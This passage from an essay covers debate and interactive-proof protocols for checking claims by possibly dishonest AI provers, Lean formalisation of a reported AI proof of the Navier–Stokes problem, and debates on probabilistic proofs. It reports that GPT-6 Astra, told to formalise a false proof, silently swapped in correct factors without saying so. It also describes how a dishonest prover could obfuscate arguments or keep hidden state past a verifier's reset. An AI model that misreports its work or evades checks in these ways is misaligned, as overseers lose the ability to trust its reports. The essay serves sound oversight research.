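People may disagree about a step, so a third version works with probabilities. Suppose A says three quarters of people would find a serious flaw in a certain study. If B disputes this, the verifier asks a sample of people and compares their answers with A's estimate. Small errors at many steps could add up, so the theorem assumes a limit *K* on their effect. If the probability of each answer shifts by at most *δ*, the probability of the final result shifts by less than *Kδ*.

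The number of questions is then proportional to *K*², however long the computation is. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also proved this theorem in Lean, with slightly different constants. But with the constants in the published protocol, the verifier would need about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, even if *K* were 1. A practical version would need much better constants.

All these versions require an argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. Doubly efficient debate can spare an expert from reading a long proof, but it doesn't help if nobody can write a proof of feasible length.

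### A flaw that neither side can find

A and B can avoid writing out the whole argument if A splits a claim into smaller claims and B chooses one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed claim until a person can judge what is left. This creates the *obfuscated arguments problem*, where A may split a false claim so that one of the parts must be false but neither debater can tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a number is the product of two unknown 300-digit primes, and debater A claims that it is prime. A divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A fast primality test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding out which would mean finding a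 factor, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

If B guesses, it has a 1 in 10 chance of choosing the range that contains the smallest factor. A then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones. Reaching a 300-digit factor takes about 300 rounds, and B has to guess correctly every time, so it almost certainly loses even though it is right about the number. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors point out that such arguments had appeared in practice, in earlier experiments by Beth Barnes.

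In *prover–estimator debate*, A, the prover, splits the claim as before. B, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to find the flaw. A then chooses a part and says whether B's probability is too high or too low. A gains if it is right and loses if it is wrong, in proportion to how far off B's probability is.

Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, and B gives each claim "there is no factor here" a probability of 0.9. If A picks a range at random and says that 0.9 is too low, its average gain is

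$$0.9\,(1 - 0.9) + 0.1\,(0 - 0.9) = 0.$$

A would need to know where the factor is to do better. B can also state that exactly one of the ten claims is false, which fits its view that the number isn't prime.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that B can always find probabilities that A can't distinguish from the truth well enough to benefit. B needs more computing power than A, but only by a limited factor. This factor grows exponentially with the number of parts in each split, so A must split claims into only a few parts at a time.

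For a true claim, A must be able to answer every smaller claim that could come up, and its argument must be *stable*. This means that if each smaller claim's answer changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, for some fairly small number *ρ*.

Their example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The claim is therefore stable with *ρ* = 4. If every argument A can find is unstable, the protocol rejects A's claim even if it is true, because it can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated one.

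The guarantee against false claims doesn't need stability, but unlike soundness in an interactive proof, it holds only on average over a distribution of questions. The definition of stability was also hard to get right. According to a footnote in the July 2026 version, an earlier version's main theorem was wrong because of the definition, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error.

### One prover and random checks

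Chen and colleagues wanted to do without the second prover. They start from *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025), which shows that no single-prover protocol with an efficient verifier can handle every computation that consults an oracle, even if the protocol only has to be sound against provers with limited computing power.

For example, a computation might ask a million questions and report whether the number of 1s among the answers is odd or even. One false answer would change the result, but a verifier that checks 1,000 random answers has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. In a debate, the opponent could point to the false answer, but a single dishonest prover won't.

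Chen and colleagues avoid this by restricting the computation or the oracle. A computation is *ε-robust* if changing up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers never changes the result. To get a false result accepted, the prover has to give many false answers, so random checks can find one.

Suppose that at least 1% of a million answers, or 10,000, must be false to change the result. The probability that *k* random checks miss them all is about 0.99ᵏ. For *k* = 460 this is just under 1%, so 460 checks find at least one false answer with a probability of about 99%. The same number of checks would be enough for a billion answers if at least 1% of them still had to be false.

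In one of the protocols, the prover uses a hash tree to commit to a list of all the questions and answers. It then uses Kilian's protocol to show that the result follows from the list. The verifier opens random entries and asks the oracle those questions.

The other restriction is that the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that one can evaluate at any number. Suppose a toy oracle squares its input, modulo 101, and a computation queries it at 2 and 3. The prover commits to a polynomial for the queries, *G*(*X*) = *X* + 1, which gives 2 at *X* = 1 and 3 at *X* = 2. The matching polynomial for the answers is *F*(*X*) = (*X* + 1)².

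To claim that the second answer is 10 instead of 9, the prover might use (*X* + 1)² + (*X* − 1). The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and asks the oracle question *G*(5) = 6. The oracle answers 36, but the false polynomial gives 40 at *X* = 5. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at *X* = 1, so one question to the oracle almost always reveals that the claim is false.

These are the numbers of questions in the four protocols, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The soundness error of the interactive proofs is 2^(−*σ*), and *d* is the number of stages when later questions depend on earlier answers.

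| Protocol | Requirement | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof, questions independent of earlier answers | *ε*-robust computation | *σ*/*ε* |
| Interactive proof, questions in *d* stages | *ε*-robust computation | *σd*/*ε* |
| Interactive argument | *ε*-robust computation | 1/*ε* |
| Interactive argument | Low-degree oracle | 1 |

The low-degree protocol could be useful for a fixed database. One can extend any database to a polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point may depend on every entry, so somebody the verifier trusts has to calculate it. The protocol doesn't help with human judgement, because the verifier would need answers at points outside the original data, and an expert can't judge lemma 57 of a paper with 20 lemmas.

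### Making the prover forget

A newer protocol for robust computations, by Guan and colleagues, restarts the AI model instead of using a hash tree. The verifier saves the model's state just after the model has computed its answers. It then asks for one answer, restores the saved state, and asks for the next. The model can't adapt its replies to earlier questions because it doesn't remember them.

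This protocol also needs about 1/*ε* questions and uses no cryptography. It would fail if the model could store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. The verifier therefore has to control the machine the model runs on, or add some further safeguard if the model runs on somebody else's server.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on computations that consulted an image classifier up to 67 million times. The verifier asked a median of about 76 questions, with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰. The error can be this low with so few random checks only if about 30% of the answers would have to be false to change the result, which means these computations were extremely robust. Checking the largest computation took an eighth as long as running it directly, excluding a one-time preparation step. For computations that consulted the classifier fewer than about seven million times, running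 them directly was faster.

### Why deductive proofs don't fit

A deductive proof isn't robust, because one false lemma can invalidate it. If one lemma in 1,000 is false, a verifier that picks lemmas at random has to check 990 of them to have a 99% chance of finding it.

Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against an occasional mistake, but the proof can still depend on a few votes. If five experts vote on each of the 1,000 lemmas, three false votes on one lemma are enough to get it accepted. A verifier would have to check about 3,900 of the 5,000 votes to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the three. Asking one expert about every lemma would be less work.

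A PCP makes one false step cause errors throughout a text, but it relies on polynomials that express the rules of proof, and nobody has such a polynomial for "an expert would accept this lemma".

Prover–estimator debate has a similar difficulty. If A splits a proof into two halves and both have to be correct, the argument is stable only with *ρ* = 2, and the effect multiplies with each split. A million steps take 20 rounds of halving, which shrinks the guaranteed reward for an honest prover to 1/2²¹, about one in two million. B's errors have to be smaller than this reward, and the bound on B's computation grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. This multiplies the bound by more than four trillion, so the debate could take far more computation than writing out all million steps.

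Doubly efficient debate suits deductive proofs better, as long as each step has a definite verdict, because B can point directly to a false lemma. If the verdicts are only probabilities, a long chain of steps can make *K* as large as the number of steps. The protocol saves questions only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of that number, so for 10,000 steps *K* must be well below 100.

Robustness is more realistic for claims that combine many separate judgements. Suppose an AI model has translated a million theorems into Lean and claims that at least 95% of the translations match the originals. If the true figure is 93%, the model has to misreport at least 20,000 judgements to support its claim, and random checks would soon find one of them. The verifier could estimate a simple percentage like this from its own sample, without a prover. The protocols save more work when the judgements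 feed into a longer calculation whose result would still hold despite some mistakes, such as a statistical analysis of thousands of studies.

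## What does an accepted interactive proof establish?

Nobody has to trust the prover when a verifier accepts a claim, but the person running the verifier still depends on several other things:

| What has to hold | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The formula expresses the intended claim | The verifier correctly accepts a different claim |
| The verifier's code follows the protocol | A bug may let false claims through |
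| The prover can't predict the verifier's random numbers | The prover can fit a false message to the next number |
| The field is large enough | A cheating prover has a good chance of getting lucky |
| In an interactive argument, the prover can't break the cryptography | The prover can change its answers after seeing the questions |

The field size is the easiest to check because it takes only arithmetic. For sumcheck with 100 variables and degree 3, the bound on the soundness error is tiny in a 61-bit field, but in a field of 101 elements it is almost 3, which guarantees nothing.

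The random numbers are easier to get wrong. Suppose the verifier's random number generator starts from the time of day in seconds. Once the prover has seen the first number, it can try all 86,400 possible starting points, find the one that produces that number, and predict every later number.

Nobody has proved the cryptographic assumptions. Cryptographers trust a good hash function because years of attempts to break it have failed. If somebody broke it next year, a live exchange from this year would still be good evidence, but an undated proof file could be a forgery.

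### What a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ means

A soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ means that *if* a claim is false, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This is not the probability that an accepted claim is false, which also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, connects the two with Bayes' theorem. If the verifier always accepts true claims from an honest prover, then

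$$\Pr[\text{false, given acceptance}] \;\le\; \text{soundness error} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{false}]}{\Pr[\text{true}]}.$$

The probabilities on the right are a person's degrees of belief before the test. Suppose a prover makes ten million claims to a verifier with a soundness error of 2⁻²³, and only one of the claims is true. The verifier accepts the true claim and, on average, about 1.2 false ones, so an accepted claim is more likely to be false than true. With a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the verifier would accept about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ false claims on average.

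Once enough rounds have made an error from unlucky coin tosses very improbable, the main risk is a bug in the verifier's code. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the code has a bug that lets this particular claim through, the total risk is about one in a million, and running more rounds of the same program won't reduce it.

The probability attached to an accepted interactive proof describes what somebody should believe about the claim, which doesn't itself become "probably true" in any mathematical sense. A number, for example, is either prime or composite, and Easwaran objects to calling one a "probable prime" because having passed a test is no more a mathematical property than having been written in red ink.

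### Does the formal theorem state the right problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that such a flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version.

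Lean's acceptance of a proof leaves open whether the formal theorem states the intended problem and whether the formal proof follows the written one.

Clay's official problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. In versions A and B, smooth solutions always exist, while in C and D they can fail to exist. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository with the Lean files, describes two theorems that correspond to C and D. The first is that for every positive viscosity there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. The second is a similar statement for flows that are periodic in space.

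The external force is the controversial part. Clay's text allows one, but most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can break down without one. Howlett (2026) reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the mathematician Luis Silvestre considers the Clay problem settled and the most important problem still unsolved. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method can't be extended to a fluid without an external force.

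The formal theorem can match the official problem and still leave out what many mathematicians wanted to know. The gap was already in the English text that Clay published in 2000, so a more careful Lean translation wouldn't have helped.

Sometimes the translation is wrong. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations, all of which Lean accepted. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Jack McCarthy, who looked at one of these books. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the book's target statements, but McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

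### Does the formal proof follow the written one?

Bastounis and colleagues focus mainly on the second question. They compared parts of OpenAI's 166-page manuscript with the Lean files and describe two mismatches in detail.

The first is in Lemma 8.6, which is about the function whose rate of change in a certain direction is a given function *F* on a two-dimensional surface. To bound the first *m* derivatives of that function, the manuscript uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it proves less than the lemma states.

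The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. One can write *F* as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave for *k* has a size of at most about |*k*|^−(*m*+4). Undoing the derivative can multiply this by |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives multiplies it by another |*k*|^*m*, which leaves

$$|k|^{-(m+4)}\cdot|k|\cdot|k|^{m} = |k|^{-3}.$$

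In two dimensions these sizes have a finite sum, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary lemma that needs |*k*|⁻⁴, which requires one more derivative. The mismatch therefore doesn't suggest an error in the manuscript, but it does mean that Lean never checked the manuscript's version of the lemma.

The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the manuscript uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The manuscript's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The manuscript also cites a published theorem for one step of its argument, whereas the Lean proof takes another route that needs only an easier fact.

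Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they argue that it doesn't show the *manuscript* to be correct. They don't claim that the manuscript is wrong. An AI system that translates a proof usually keeps revising the Lean version until Lean accepts it. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system is likely to replace it with something else in the Lean version.

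They show this with the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0 this product is −1, but the polynomial is 1. Astra was told to write the same argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so and returned a valid proof.

They also claim, much more generally, that no AI system can translate all mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, and then makes an easy statement about 1/(*n* + 1). The statement is meaningless if no such *n* exists, and no program can always tell whether one does. Lean accepts a translation anyway, because its function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set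 is empty.

This limit applies to a whole family of texts rather than any single text, much as NP and coNP describe families of claims. Human translators can't decide every such case either. So the result rules out a perfect general-purpose translator, but it doesn't establish how hard it would be to translate the Navier–Stokes manuscript faithfully.

Despite the mismatches, anyone who only needs the theorem can rely on Lean. But someone who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with four derivatives has to check it by hand or ask for a Lean proof of that exact statement.

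### Arithmetisation is another translation

An interactive proof doesn't come with a written argument, so the verifier's user only has to examine the statement. But the protocol adds an extra translation of the statement, from a formula into a polynomial.

The formula "*x* or *y*" has three satisfying assignments. Suppose a programmer represents "or" by *a* + *b* and forgets to subtract *ab*. The polynomial is then *x* + *y*, and its values at the four assignments add up to

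$$0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.$$

The verifier will now accept the claim that the count is 4 and almost certainly reject the true claim that it is 3. More rounds or a larger field would not reveal the mistake, because the protocol is working correctly and the error is in the sum it was given to check.

The same shortcut would be fine if the question were only whether any assignment satisfies the formula. For a formula made of clauses, if the prime is large enough, the sum is zero exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. So someone has to check the translation against both the formula and the question.

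This translation follows fixed rules, unlike the one from English into Lean. A single proof in a proof assistant can therefore show that, for every formula the verifier receives, the program's polynomial has the right value at every input of zeros and ones. That proof doesn't cover the step from the English claim to the formula, so a person still has to read the formula and check that it matches the claim.

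### Is a probabilistic proof a proof?

Mathematicians usually don't publish a theorem if their only evidence is that it passed a randomized test, even an extremely reliable one. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that they have no good *epistemic* reason for this, meaning no good reason to do with finding out what is true.

He considered several possible reasons, which Easwaran goes through in detail. Deductive proofs are not always certain. One as long as the classification of finite simple groups almost certainly contains invalid steps, while a random test can easily have an error probability below one in a billion. One might reply that a deductive proof can fail only if somebody made a mistake, while a random test can fail through bad luck alone. But mathematicians also accept proofs with missing steps. Gödel only outlined a proof of his second incompleteness theorem, and a full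 proof came later.

Fallis thought it was nice but not required for a proof to provide understanding, since journals publish opaque proofs if they are the first proofs of interesting results. In the mailing-list post *more on probabilistic proofs*, Fallis was inclined to think that results with a probabilistic proof ought to appear in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

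Easwaran accepts all these arguments for the sake of discussion, but suggests a reason that Fallis missed. A proof is *transferable* if an expert can become convinced of the theorem just by considering its steps, without having to trust whoever wrote it. A long proof can be transferable, and so can one with gaps that an expert knows how to fill.

A random test isn't transferable in this sense, because the reader has to believe that the numbers were random. The Miller–Rabin primality test is an example. To test 65, it takes a number *r* and squares it repeatedly, modulo 65. The number 65 passes if *r* is 1 or if 64 appears among *r*, *r*², *r*⁴, *r*⁸, *r*¹⁶ and *r*³². With *r* = 2 the remainders are 2, 4, 16, 61, 16 and 61, so 65 fails and must be composite.

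But 8² = 64, so 65 passes with *r* = 8. It also passes with 18, 47 and 57. A dishonest author could publish correct calculations for these four numbers as evidence that 65 is prime. Only six of the 64 possible values of *r* let 65 pass, so a random choice would probably have shown that 65 is composite, but the reader can't see whether the author chose at random.

Easwaran considers having everyone take their test numbers from the same list, such as successive digits of π. The author then can't choose the test numbers, but may still be able to choose which number is tested. If a theorem only requires *some* member of a large set to be prime, the author could search the set for a composite number that happens to pass.

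Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replies that readers don't need the author's random numbers because they can run Miller–Rabin with their own. This is similar to filling in the gaps in a proof sketch, which different readers may also do differently. What the author did on a particular day is a historical fact, and Jackson thinks it is absurd to expect a mathematical text to prove it.

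In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, Fallis grants that the mathematical community's goals matter as well as individuals' goals, but argues that transferability still doesn't explain why mathematicians reject probabilistic proofs *completely*. A journal could, for instance, accept them and label them clearly.

Jackson's reply works well for Miller–Rabin, because any computer can run the test. To check an interactive proof, a reader also needs access to the prover. If the prover is a published program that runs in an hour, readers can query it themselves. If it is an AI model that a company has withdrawn, or one that needs months of computing time to respond, most readers will only have a record of someone else's exchange with it.

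### Passing on a record of the exchange

With hidden coins, such a record may be worthless to anyone else. In the protocol for non-isomorphic graphs, it consists of 20 relabelled graphs and the prover's 20 correct answers. Anyone can write such a record without a prover by tossing a coin to choose each graph, relabelling it, and writing down the coin's result as the "answer". This works even if the two graphs are isomorphic. The record convinced the verifier only because the prover hadn't seen the coins, which a third party doesn't know.

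Publishing a hash of the coins in advance shows that the verifier chose them before the prover answered, but not that the verifier kept them secret from the prover.

Public coins are more promising, because the record then only has to show that each random number came after the message it tests. The numbers could come from a public service that publishes a new one every minute and that nobody involved controls. The prover would have a trusted party time-stamp each message, or a hash of it, before the next number came out. At one round per minute, sumcheck for a formula with 100 variables would take less than two hours, and the 5,150-round protocol for quantified formulas would take about three and a half days.

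As with Kaltofen's cloud server, readers then have to trust the service and the time stamps. They could also help choose the random challenge themselves. Each person publishes a hash of a secret random number before the prover sends its message, and they all reveal their numbers afterwards. The verifier adds the numbers modulo the size of the field. If at least one person chose at random and kept the number secret, nobody could have predicted the total. Someone who dislikes the total might refuse to reveal their number, so the group needs a rule for that. Participants only have to trust their own number, but someone who reads the record later has to trust at least one participant.

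The Fiat–Shamir transformation goes further because it yields a file that anyone can check at any time, without knowing when or how the prover made it. This comes close to Easwaran's idea of transferability. The reader still has to believe that the hash function is good enough, but the function is a public mathematical object, so this belief doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

However, a dishonest prover can retry in private until it finds hash values that let a false claim pass, much as a dishonest author can search for a composite number that passes a primality test. With a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, even 2⁶⁰ attempts (about a billion billion) would succeed with a probability of only about 2⁻⁴⁰, or one in a trillion.

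Fiat–Shamir doesn't work directly for protocols with hidden coins, because the prover computes the hash values and so knows them. For graph non-isomorphism, we would have to start from the public-coin version, which counts pairs.

### Certainty without understanding

Readers of even a perfect record of an interactive proof may learn nothing except that the claim is true. Zero-knowledge protocols are designed to guarantee this. OpenAI did publish its argument for Navier–Stokes, but mathematicians have had trouble learning from it.

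In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans". It doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Both believed the theorem, and Gómez-Serrano said that the consensus was based on the Lean code having compiled.

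According to The Indian Express, Terence Tao argued more broadly in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026 that failed attempts and partial progress on an open problem can be worth more than the final solution. He described open problems as "lighthouses", which help mathematicians navigate but are not the destination. If AI systems reach the solution too quickly, he argued, mathematicians may never explore other approaches or find the ideas those approaches would have led to. He called further "blind optimization of problem-solving alone" actively harmful to mathematics in the long term.

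Certified results can also be valuable before anyone understands them. Many theorems have the form "if the Riemann Hypothesis is true, then …". Once a kernel accepts a proof of the hypothesis, all of these theorems hold without the "if", whether or not anyone can follow the proof. Researchers also learn from a certified answer which side of a question to work on.

Outside pure mathematics, people may only want certainty. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, gives the examples of checking that a smart contract limits somebody's liability or that a critical algorithm is correct. He estimates that formalising OpenAI's manuscript by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, compared with the 17 hours that OpenAI reports. The estimate is rough because it assumes that a research page takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, and the comparison is between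 people's working time and an AI system's running time. But even if his estimate were ten times too high, the saving would still be very large.

These two positions are compatible if mathematicians keep working on a problem after a machine has settled it, and there is some evidence that they do. Three people took only ten days to show why OpenAI's Navier–Stokes method needs an external force, a kind of insight the manuscript didn't provide. But Tao is concerned about the paths people won't explore because the answer is already known, and we can't learn much about that from one early example.

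Those three had an argument to work on, because the manuscript and the Lean files, however badly written, contain the steps that lead to the theorem. But an accepted sumcheck for a formula with 100 variables leaves about 400 coefficients, whose values depend on the verifier's random numbers. They can't be rewritten as an explanation. Mathematicians who wanted one would have to ask the prover for something the protocol doesn't require, such as the program it used or the structure it found in the problem. If the prover searched every case, there may be no better explanation than the search itself.
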